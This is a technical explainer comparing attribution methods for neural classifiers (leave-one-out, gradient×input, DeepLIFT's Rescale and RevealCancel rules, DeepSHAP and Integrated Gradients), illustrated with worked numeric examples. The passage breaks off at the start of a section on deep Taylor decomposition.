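# Leave-one-out and difference-from-reference attribution in neural classifiers

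## Three ways to ask what an input feature contributed

An attribution method takes one prediction of a trained model and gives each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for how much that part contributed to the prediction. The parts, or features, are usually pixels in an image and words or phrases in a text. People use these scores to check whether a model relies on the right features. For example, they might check whether an image classifier outputs "boat" because of the hull or the water around it, or which phrase in a film review produced the label "negative". Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different scores for the same prediction, partly because "how much did this feature contribute?" has more than one sensible interpretation.

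### What a classifier computes

A neural classifier works on a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. For an image, these can be pixel brightnesses. For a text, the network first looks up a vector (an embedding) for each word, so each word corresponds to a block of numbers.

The numbers pass through a sequence of layers, each made of simple units, the neurons. Neuron j takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below and adds a constant, the bias:

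zⱼ = bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ

It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to zⱼ. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Activations between the input and the output are called hidden activations, and a layer's hidden activations together form a hidden representation of the input. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

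The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. A function with the name softmax turns the logits s₁, s₂, … into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose a review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Together, these probabilities are the label distribution.

An attribution method must explain one of these outputs, and the choice can change a feature's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the logit of a target class. Other researchers use the probability, which depends on the logits of all the classes. If deleting a word lowers the "negative" logit from 0 to −1 and leaves the "positive" logit at 2, the probability of "positive" rises from 0.88 to 0.95. The word's score for "positive" is then zero when measured by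 the logit and negative when measured by the probability.

### The derivative, the difference and the removal

Fix a trained model, one input x and one output f(x). What number should each feature xᵢ get?

One way is to take the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. This takes little compute, because backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, yields the derivatives for all features in a single backward pass. But the derivative measures sensitivity rather than contribution. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity to small changes tells us what would make an image more or less a car, but not what makes it a car, which is the more basic question. To estimate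 a contribution, one can multiply the derivative by the difference between the feature's value and some starting value. The popular gradient×input method multiplies it by the feature's own value, which is equivalent to using a starting value of zero.

Another way is to choose a neutral input, the reference x⁰, and divide the difference f(x) − f(x⁰) among the features. For handwritten digits on a black background, an all-black image is a natural reference. In the DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) require the shares to add up to the whole difference. They call this property summation-to-delta; it is also known as completeness. It fixes the total but doesn't determine each feature's share. Montavon and colleagues describe a related approach that starts from a root point, an input where f is zero,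 so that the shares account for f(x) itself, at least approximately.

The remaining answer is to take the feature away, run the model again and record the change. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, stated the idea broadly: erase a word, one coordinate of a word vector or a hidden unit, and measure what happens to the log-likelihood of the correct label. For single words, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, write the score as

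f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

where f(y | x) is the probability of the predicted class y and x₋ᵢ is the sentence without word i. This is leave-one-out. A positive score means that the removal lowered the model's confidence. They also show how the derivative can stand in for the removal. If one treats f as a straight line in the word's embedding, the score becomes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, and the second run is unnecessary. How good the substitute is depends on how straight f really is.

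### The linear case, where all three agree

Take a model with no nonlinear step at all:

y = b + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ at every point. Multiplying it by the feature's difference from its reference value gives wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰).

For the difference from the reference, subtract y⁰ = b + Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ⁰ from y. The bias cancels, which leaves

y − y⁰ = Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰)

Each term contains only one feature, so the natural share of feature i is again wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰), which is what DeepLIFT assigns in a linear layer.

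For leave-one-out, suppose we remove feature i by setting it to xᵢ⁰. The other terms stay the same, so the output drops by wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰).

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the linear case with two investments. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, and an investor has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so by that measure the second investment matters far more, and an extra dollar should go there. Against a reference of zero, the ranking reverses, because the first contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second $10,000 (misprinted in the paper as $1,000). The ranking also depends on the reference. If we compare with an investor who had already put $100,000 into the first investment and nothing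 into the second, the first contributes nothing and the second accounts for the whole $10,000 difference.

The three methods therefore agree only if the derivative is multiplied by the feature's difference from its reference value, all three use the same reference, and removing a feature means resetting it to that value. Deleting a word from a sentence does not quite meet the last condition, because it also shortens the sentence and shifts every later word.

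### What nonlinearity changes

The smallest example of the problem is a product. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1, with the reference (0, 0), where it is 0. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, so leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, twice the difference to be explained. Integrated Gradients, which averages the derivative along the straight line from the reference to the input, gives each feature ½. So does the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all orders in which the features could be added. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other, so the output can't be credited to either one alone.

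Gradient times difference happens to agree with leave-one-out here, but the three methods can give three different answers even for a single ReLU neuron. Let y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), again with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The output is 0.5 at the input and 0 at the reference.

| Method | Calculation for one feature | Score | Sum over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × difference | slope of 1 times distance of 1 | 1 | 2 |
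| Leave-one-out | 0.5 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Difference from reference, shared equally | (0.5 − 0) / 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The gradient score applies the slope at the input to the whole distance from the reference, although the neuron is flat for three quarters of that distance. Leave-one-out correctly measures the effect of removing each feature alone, but removing either one switches the neuron off, so the sum counts the same 0.5 twice. The equal shares add up to the true difference but understate the effect of removing one feature. Leave-one-out can also undercount. When either of two features is enough for the full output, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

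Ancona and colleagues compared several methods, including gradient×input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out with a zero reference. They asked whether, for every set of n features, a method's scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero together. Leave-one-out meets this condition for n = 1 by construction, and methods with summation-to-delta meet it when n covers all the features. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared meets it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, in which case they all give the same scores. Intuitively, ten features get only ten scores, but those scores would have to account for the effects of removing 1,023 different non-empty sets of features.

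In their experiments, a shallow network for classifying film reviews was nearly linear, with each word contributing about the same amount whatever its context, and all the methods agreed. On a network for handwritten digits, they deleted pixels in order of attribution score. The leave-one-out order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order had the larger effect. Leave-one-out scores are good at finding the few features that matter most on their own, which is a different task from accounting for many features acting together.

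The choice of reference is another source of disagreement. For x₁x₂, changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, although the model and prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid, but for different comparisons, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Explanations also disagree beyond toy functions. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, which the survey cites, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

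### Two procedures with the name leave-one-out

Data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to its training set. One method is to train a model on all the data, delete one training example, train again and compare the two models. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is the same technique as removing input features, a direct perturbation, applied to a different object. Their overview of methods calls the training-set version, which has a long history in statistics, leave-one-out and lists the input version as occlusion.

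Removing a training example takes far more computation than removing an input feature, because the model has to be trained again rather than just run once more. In *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on data attribution, measuring the effect of 50 training examples took 2,550 training runs. Each of 50 random seeds required one model trained on all the data and 50 models each missing a different example.

Both uses of the name "leave-one-out" are current. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses it for a method that removes one component from the record of an AI agent's work and measures, without retraining, how much the average log-likelihood of the behaviour being explained falls. From here on, leave-one-out (LOO) means removing part of the input.

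### Faithfulness and plausibility

A reader who sees the word "dreadful" highlighted in a negative review will tend to believe the explanation, whatever the classifier relied on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They consider it dangerous to confuse the two, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not match what the program computed.

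They also invent a case to show how a test can mislead. A system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking explanations, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier arrived at its output. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Human ratings of explanations are not evidence either, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need it. Ancona and colleagues similarly worry that judging heat maps by eye favours methods whose maps look the way the viewer expects.

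A common alternative is to erase the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. This avoids human opinion, but it closely resembles leave-one-out and so probably favors it. Jacovi and Goldberg also note that heat maps are based on the assumption of linearity, meaning that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The product and the ReLU neuron above both violate this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the graded view.

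### The methods, and a classifier that connects them

DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition both pass a quantity backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input feature has a share of it. Leave-one-out ignores the inside of the network and compares the outputs of two runs, one with the feature and one without it. SelfExplain, a text classifier that Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues presented in *SELFEXPLAIN* (2021), draws on both ideas. Rajagopal and colleagues cite DeepLIFT and deep Taylor decomposition as their motivation for scoring phrases by differences in activations, but they set out to estimate the label distribution without a given phrase. Leave-one-out obtains that distribution by deleting the phrase and running the classifier again. SelfExplain skips the second run and subtracts one hidden representation from another, so the validity of its scores depends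 on whether the subtraction approximates the effect of removing the phrase.

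## DeepLIFT: sharing out the difference from a reference input

Derivatives and single removals have a weakness in common: both can give a score of zero to features that clearly matter. Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) partly to avoid this. They illustrate the problem with a network that has two inputs and one hidden neuron:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

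For non-negative inputs i₁ and i₂, the output y equals their sum up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger sums. At (1, 1), either input alone would keep the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Both derivatives are also 0, because the output is flat around (1, 1). Yet the output is 0 at (0, 0), so the two inputs together account for the entire output of 1 at (1, 1). Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and address it by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.

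### From differences to multipliers

DeepLIFT starts with two ordinary runs of the network, one on the reference and one on the actual input. Each neuron t then has a reference activation t⁰, an actual activation t and a difference-from-reference Δt = t − t⁰. If the neurons x₁, …, xₙ together determine t, each of them gets a contribution C(xᵢ, t), and the contributions must satisfy summation-to-delta:

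Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

The method does not compute these contributions directly. It works with multipliers, where a multiplier is a contribution divided by the difference that it belongs to:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

If a neuron is 2 above its reference activation and contributes 1 to the output, its multiplier is ½. A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitely small change, and multipliers follow the same chain rule as derivatives. For inputs xᵢ, hidden neurons yⱼ and an output z,

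m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

This rule preserves summation-to-delta. If we multiply both sides by Δxᵢ and sum over i, the terms m(xᵢ, yⱼ)Δxᵢ add up to Δyⱼ for each hidden neuron. That leaves Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z)Δyⱼ, which is Δz.

Once we choose a rule for each type of layer, a single backward pass gives the scores of all the input features for one output. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for every feature, so a 500-word review takes 500 extra runs.

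### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, the Linear rule uses the weight wᵢ as the multiplier. The bias cancels when the reference output is subtracted from y, so DeepLIFT assigns it no share.

The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as ReLU. Since y depends only on x, all of Δy must come from x, and the multiplier is Δy/Δx. On a graph of the function, this is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point, whereas the derivative is the slope at the actual point. When Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

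In the saturated network, the hidden neuron has input z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ and activation h = max(0, z), and the output is y = 1 − h.

| | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier from either input to z is the weight, −1. From z to h it is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. Their product is (−1)(0.5)(−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its reference by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the output's difference of 1.

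The Rescale rule also removes sudden jumps in the scores. For example, a single neuron ReLU(x − 10) with a reference input of 0 outputs 0 at x = 9.99, and gradient×input is also 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so gradient×input assigns 10.01 to x and implicitly −10 to the bias. Rescale gives x a multiplier of 0.01/10.01 and a contribution of 0.01, equal to the output.

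### RevealCancel, for inputs that cancel

Rescale fails in a different situation, and the minimum of two numbers is enough to show it. A network can compute the minimum with one ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

For the input (3, 1), the hidden neuron receives h₁ = 3 − 1 = 2 and outputs h₂ = 2, and the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1. For the reference input (0, 0), all three values are 0. Rescale works as follows.

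1. By the Linear rule, i₁ contributes 3 to h₁ and i₂ contributes −1.
2. The multiplier from h₁ to h₂ is 2/2 = 1, so the contributions to h₂ are also 3 and −1.
3. The output is i₁ − h₂. The first input gains 3 directly and loses 3 through h₂, which leaves 0. The second input gets −(−1) = 1.

Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller input, although setting either input to 0 would reduce the minimum to 0. Leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the total. Gradient×input and Integrated Gradients give the same result as Rescale, because the second input is always the smaller one on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the derivative with respect to the first is zero along the whole line.

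The cause is that Rescale applies one multiplier to both the 3 and the −1. On its own, the −1 would have no effect, because the ReLU of a negative number is 0. It matters only after the 3 has pushed the neuron above zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore introduced a second rule for nonlinear functions, RevealCancel, which splits a neuron's input difference into a positive part Δx⁺ and a negative part Δx⁻. It measures the effect of each part twice, alone and after the other part, and takes the average:

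Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

In the example x⁰ = 0, Δx⁺ = 3, Δx⁻ = −1 and f is ReLU, so

Δy⁺ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 3) = −0.5

The first input now contributes 2.5 to the hidden neuron and the second contributes −0.5. At the output, the first gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the second gets −(−0.5) = 0.5. In general, RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum, regardless of which input is smaller.

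The Linear rule sorts its terms wᵢΔxᵢ by sign to keep the positive and negative parts separate over several layers. If a neuron's positive and negative parts cancel exactly, Δxᵢ is 0, and DeepLIFT uses half the weight as the multiplier on each side so that both parts still receive a share.

RevealCancel separates only inputs that push in opposite directions. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) at (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both inputs increase the sum inside the ReLU. RevealCancel therefore gives the same result as Rescale, dividing the output of 2.5 in proportion to the inputs, with 1.875 for x₁ and 0.625 for x₂. Averaging over the two orders of adding the inputs would give 2 and 0.5.

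### Logits, probabilities and the softmax adjustment

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability. Scores for the probability are hard to compare from one input to another. Suppose the probability is o = σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, and the reference is (0, 0). At the reference o is 0.5, so the contributions can't add up to more than 0.5. With the input (50, 0), o is practically 1 and x₁ gets 0.5. With the input (100, 100), o is still practically 1, but the two features share the 0.5, so x₁ gets only 0.25 even though its contribution to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100.

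The logit brings its own problem. A feature that raises the logits of all classes equally does not change the probabilities at all, yet it gets a positive score for every class. DeepLIFT can correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

C′(x, k) = C(x, k) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, j)

In the earlier film review, one word contributed 1 to the "negative" logit and 0 to the "positive" one. Subtracting the mean of 0.5 gives adjusted scores of 0.5 for "negative" and −0.5 for "positive". The word now counts against "positive", as it does when one measures its effect on the probability. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier version of the method that gets the same effect by subtracting the class average from the weights of the last layer.

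The adjustment treats all classes alike, regardless of their probability. Suppose there are three classes, and a word adds 3 to the logit of a class with almost no probability and nothing to the other two. The word then gets an adjusted score of −1 for each of the other two, even if their probabilities hardly change. The adjusted score is therefore only a rough guide to how the label distribution would change.

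### The experiments on digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a convolutional network with 99.2% test accuracy. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3. They subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for the original digit, then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured success by the change in the log-odds between the two digits (the difference between their logits) over 1,000 test images.

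DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did better than gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals. Using Rescale on some of the layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient×input, and Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and sudden jumps are uncommon on this data. If so, the advantage came from handling positive and negative parts separately rather than from using a reference. The comparison did not include leave-one-out or other methods that remove features. The test replaced pixels with black, their value in the reference, so it checks the scores against only one kind of removal.

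The DNA experiment used generated sequences of 200 letters, into which were inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1 was, and whether TAL1 was. We therefore know in advance what good scores should look like. TAL1 motifs should score high for the TAL1 task and low for the GATA1 task. For the task that requires both, each motif should score higher when the other is present, and clear examples of a motif should score higher than weak ones.

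Guided backpropagation, multiplied by the input, wrongly gave importance to TAL1 in the GATA1 task and did not show that the two motifs worked together. Its scores and those of gradient×input also showed the threshold jump described above, rising suddenly once a motif match reached a certain strength and then differing little among stronger matches. Gradient×input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave clear TAL1 motifs a score of zero or less in the task that required both motifs. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, as one would expect, because requiring both motifs resembles taking the minimum of two inputs.

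The best combination used RevealCancel only on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the two convolutional layers. Using RevealCancel throughout gave noisier scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons work as motif detectors, and that input to a detector that doesn't fire is probably noise. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has an input of −1 at the reference, a positive change of 3 and a negative change of −2.5. Its input is then −0.5, so its output is 0 in both runs. Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel computes Δy⁺ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(0 − 0) = 1 and Δy⁻ = −1, so it passes back positive and negative contributions even though the output didn't change.

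Neither rule is therefore better in every case, and a user has to judge which neurons are informative when inactive. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. The documentation of the original code, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, recommends the mixed setting for genomics. It also notes that three widely used alternatives, DeepExplain, DeepSHAP and Captum, do not support RevealCancel. Anyone who runs DeepLIFT through those libraries gets Rescale, which fails on the minimum.

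### What to use as the reference

Every DeepLIFT score is relative to a reference input, which the rules do not specify. For the digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a black image (all zeros). For DNA, where four numbers per position indicate which of the letters A, C, G and T is present, they used the background frequencies of the letters (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3). They also tried shuffled copies of the input sequence and averaged the scores over the copies.

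Zero is a poor reference for raw DNA input, because exactly one of the four numbers at each position is 1 and an all-zero position corresponds to no letter. Adding the same constant to all four weights at a position and subtracting it from the bias leaves the output on real sequences unchanged, but it changes the scores if the reference is zero. In the 2016 version, Shrikumar and colleagues therefore centred the four weights on their mean before using a reference of zero, so that zero stood for an average letter. Using background frequencies as the reference avoids the problem for the position's total score, because the four differences from the reference add up to zero, so the constant cancels.

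In an image, a pixel that has the same value in the input and the reference has Δx = 0, so its contribution is 0 whatever its multiplier. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, point out that white pixels differ from a black reference by up to 255, while black pixels don't differ at all. A black object can therefore get a contribution of 0 even if the network relies on it. According to Ancona and colleagues, this ambiguity arises because most networks cannot accept a missing feature, so the value that stands for "missing" is also one that a real feature can have.

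Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show the effect of the reference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using a network that was 75.56% accurate. When the reference was a single black image, dark pixels got little credit even where they made up much of the picture. They got a large share when the scores were averaged over 1,000 random training images used as references. Chen and colleagues call the second result more sensible, though they judge this by looking at the images. The experiment shows that a black reference reduces the credit given to dark pixels, but it doesn't measure how much the network used them.

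They also choose the reference to suit the question. One of their networks predicts whether a person will die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with the general population, age and sex get most of the weight. If the reference is other older men instead, sex gets no weight, age matters less and physical activity matters much more. They tested both sets of scores by resetting features to the average of older men, and the scores that used older men as the reference did much better. This is to be expected, since the test and those scores use the same comparison.

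The kundajelab documentation suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing a reference that keeps the properties one does not care about and scrambles the ones of interest. Shuffled DNA fits this well because it keeps the sequence's composition but destroys its motifs. For photographs, using a blurred copy of the image as the reference makes the outlines of objects stand out, while a black reference gives more confusing scores. The documentation still describes finding the best reference as an open problem. A useful check is to run the network on the proposed reference and see whether the output is what one would expect from a neutral input.

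### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

The halves in the RevealCancel formulas come from an idea in game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the effect of adding feature i to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features arrive in random order. Leave-one-out, with removal to the reference value, keeps just one of these terms, the one in which i arrives last. Shapley values always add up to the output's difference-from-reference, but the exact calculation needs the output for every possible set of features.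 With 20 features that already means more than a million runs.

For the minimum of 3 and 1, either input alone gives 0 and both together give 1, so the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. RevealCancel gives exactly these values, but Rescale does not. Sarpong and Commey state that DeepSHAP, which applies the Rescale rule, is exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single reference. The minimum network is a counterexample because it has only linear and ReLU layers.

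Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, explain where the two rules depart from Shapley values. Rescale finds the correct value for the nonlinear function alone, which is trivial because the function has only one input, then divides it among the neurons below in proportion to their weighted differences. RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values for two players, the positive and negative groups, then divides each group's value proportionally. Both rules also treat each layer separately and multiply the results. The review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) concludes that these steps make DeepLIFT a biased estimator of Shapley values. DASP, a slower method that passes probability distributions through the network, had a smaller bias.

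The link to Shapley values also led to a better way of using several references. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee called DeepLIFT's rules "intuitive, but arbitrary" and proposed deriving them from Shapley values. Their method, Deep SHAP, followed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and used a single reference, the average of the training inputs. In 2019 Chen and colleagues corrected this by computing the scores against each reference and averaging the scores, instead of averaging the references first.

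Averaging the references before computing scores can give a different result from averaging the scores afterwards, as a single ReLU shows. Let the input be 3 and the two references −2 and 2. The average reference is 0, which gives the input a score of 3 − 0 = 3. Scored against each reference separately, the input gets 3 − 0 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which average to 2. Only the second method matches the difference between the output, 3, and the average output over the references, 1. Averaging the scores is also correct in general for exact Shapley values. When absent features take their values from a randomly chosen reference, v(S) is an average over references, and because the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of such terms, the average can be taken at the end. This proof applies only to exact Shapley values, so averaging does not correct the errors of the Rescale rule.

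*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) illustrates these scores with a network that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. For one day it predicts 2,994, and the DeepSHAP scores of the weather and calendar features add up to −1,416, which is this prediction minus the average prediction over the reference days. Temperature has a strong influence, as expected on a day of about 8 °C in a dataset that averages about 15 °C.

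Using more references takes more compute but should make the scores more stable. Koenen and Wright's software uses at most 100 by default, and tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap*, a genomics tool, generates 20 shuffled copies of each sequence. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, used 40 training samples for each data split. The researchers expected smaller sets to give unstable scores, and they caution that the scores may still depend on which samples they drew.

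### When DeepLIFT equals other methods

Ancona and colleagues put DeepLIFT and two other methods into a common form. Each method multiplies a feature's difference from a starting value by a modified derivative of the output, in which another ratio may replace the slope f′(z) at each neuron with input z and activation f(z).

| Method | Ratio at each neuron | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | f′(z) | 0 |
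| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x⁰ |

The second method, ε-LRP, is the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output itself, without subtracting a reference output, and passes it back in proportion to each neuron's weighted activation. The ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The table shows when the methods coincide:

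- ε-LRP equals gradient×input if every nonlinear function is a ReLU and ε is negligible. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the slope.
- ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with Rescale if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, as with ReLU or tanh. All neurons then have a reference activation of zero, and the two ratios are identical.

Gradient×input, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT all agree only when the network uses ReLUs without biases and the reference is zero. Koenen and Wright's summary leaves out the condition on biases, but the scores can differ without it. For the neuron ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, gradient×input and ε-LRP both give x a score of 11, while DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives it 1. For activation functions such as the sigmoid, where f(0) is not 0, f(z)/z can become extremely large near z = 0, and Ancona and colleagues found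 that ε-LRP then produced no meaningful scores.

DeepLIFT is less closely related to Integrated Gradients. For a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of the inputs, the two methods agree exactly, because the average slope along the straight line from z⁰ to z is the Rescale ratio. Deng and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT with Rescale as Integrated Gradients applied layer by layer. Over several layers the results can differ, because DeepLIFT multiplies average slopes, and a product of averages generally doesn't equal the average of the products.

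DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can give different scores for the same two-layer network. Let h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and y = ReLU(h + x₂ − 1), with the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The output y is 1 at the input and 0 at the reference. At each ReLU, the ratio of the change in output to the change in input is ½, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of ½ · ½ · 2 = ½ and x₂ a score of ½ · 1 = ½. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the input. The output ReLU is active only on the last third of that line, where both derivatives are 1, so x₁ gets a score of 2/3 and x₂ gets 1/3. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the total change in y.

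In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT's scores correlated very highly with those of Integrated Gradients, especially on simple networks, and they regard DeepLIFT as a good and faster approximation. The speed helps when there are many references, since Integrated Gradients needs a series of gradients for each one. DeepLIFT may also have an advantage on some inputs, such as DNA sequences. Integrated Gradients uses points on the line between the reference and the input. Slides in NVIDIA's *Understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning* point out that, between two DNA sequences, these points are blends of letters, unlike anything in the training data, and that networks can behave unpredictably on them. DeepLIFT avoids these blends because it runs the whole network only on the reference and the input.

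The agreement breaks down when a network multiplies activations by each other, as the gates of an LSTM do. (An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text word by word, and its gates control what it retains.) Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can then lose summation-to-delta, the property it was built around. Their example is

ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (2, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), both factors are 1, so the output is 1. The paper's version of DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative for the product, which is 1 for each factor. For x₁, the Rescale ratio is ½ and the difference from the reference is 2, so the score is 1. For x₂, the ratio and the difference are both 1, so the score is also 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the true difference in output. Integrated Gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which add up to 1.

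The failure comes from the treatment of the product, however, and the 2016 version of DeepLIFT already contained a rule that avoids it. For a product ab, Shrikumar and colleagues split the joint effect evenly, with the multipliers

m(a) = b⁰ + ½Δb and m(b) = a⁰ + ½Δa

In the example both multipliers are ½, so x₁ and x₂ each get ½ and the sum is correct again. The 2017 paper does not include this rule. According to kundajelab, DeepExplain, the software by Ancona and colleagues, uses the ordinary derivative for products, while DeepSHAP uses a rule that preserves the sum. A third approach treats the gate as a fixed weight and gives all the credit to the other factor. Two programs that both offer "DeepLIFT" can therefore give different scores for the same LSTM, or for the same transformer, whose attention layers also multiply activations.

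## Deep Taylor decomposition: expanding each neuron around a point where it is zero

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on one reference input, which the user must choose. Deep Taylor decomposition instead finds a separate comparison point for each neuron, a nearby point where the neuron's relevance is zero. Montavon, Bach and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), and Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues published a revised version under the same title in 2017.

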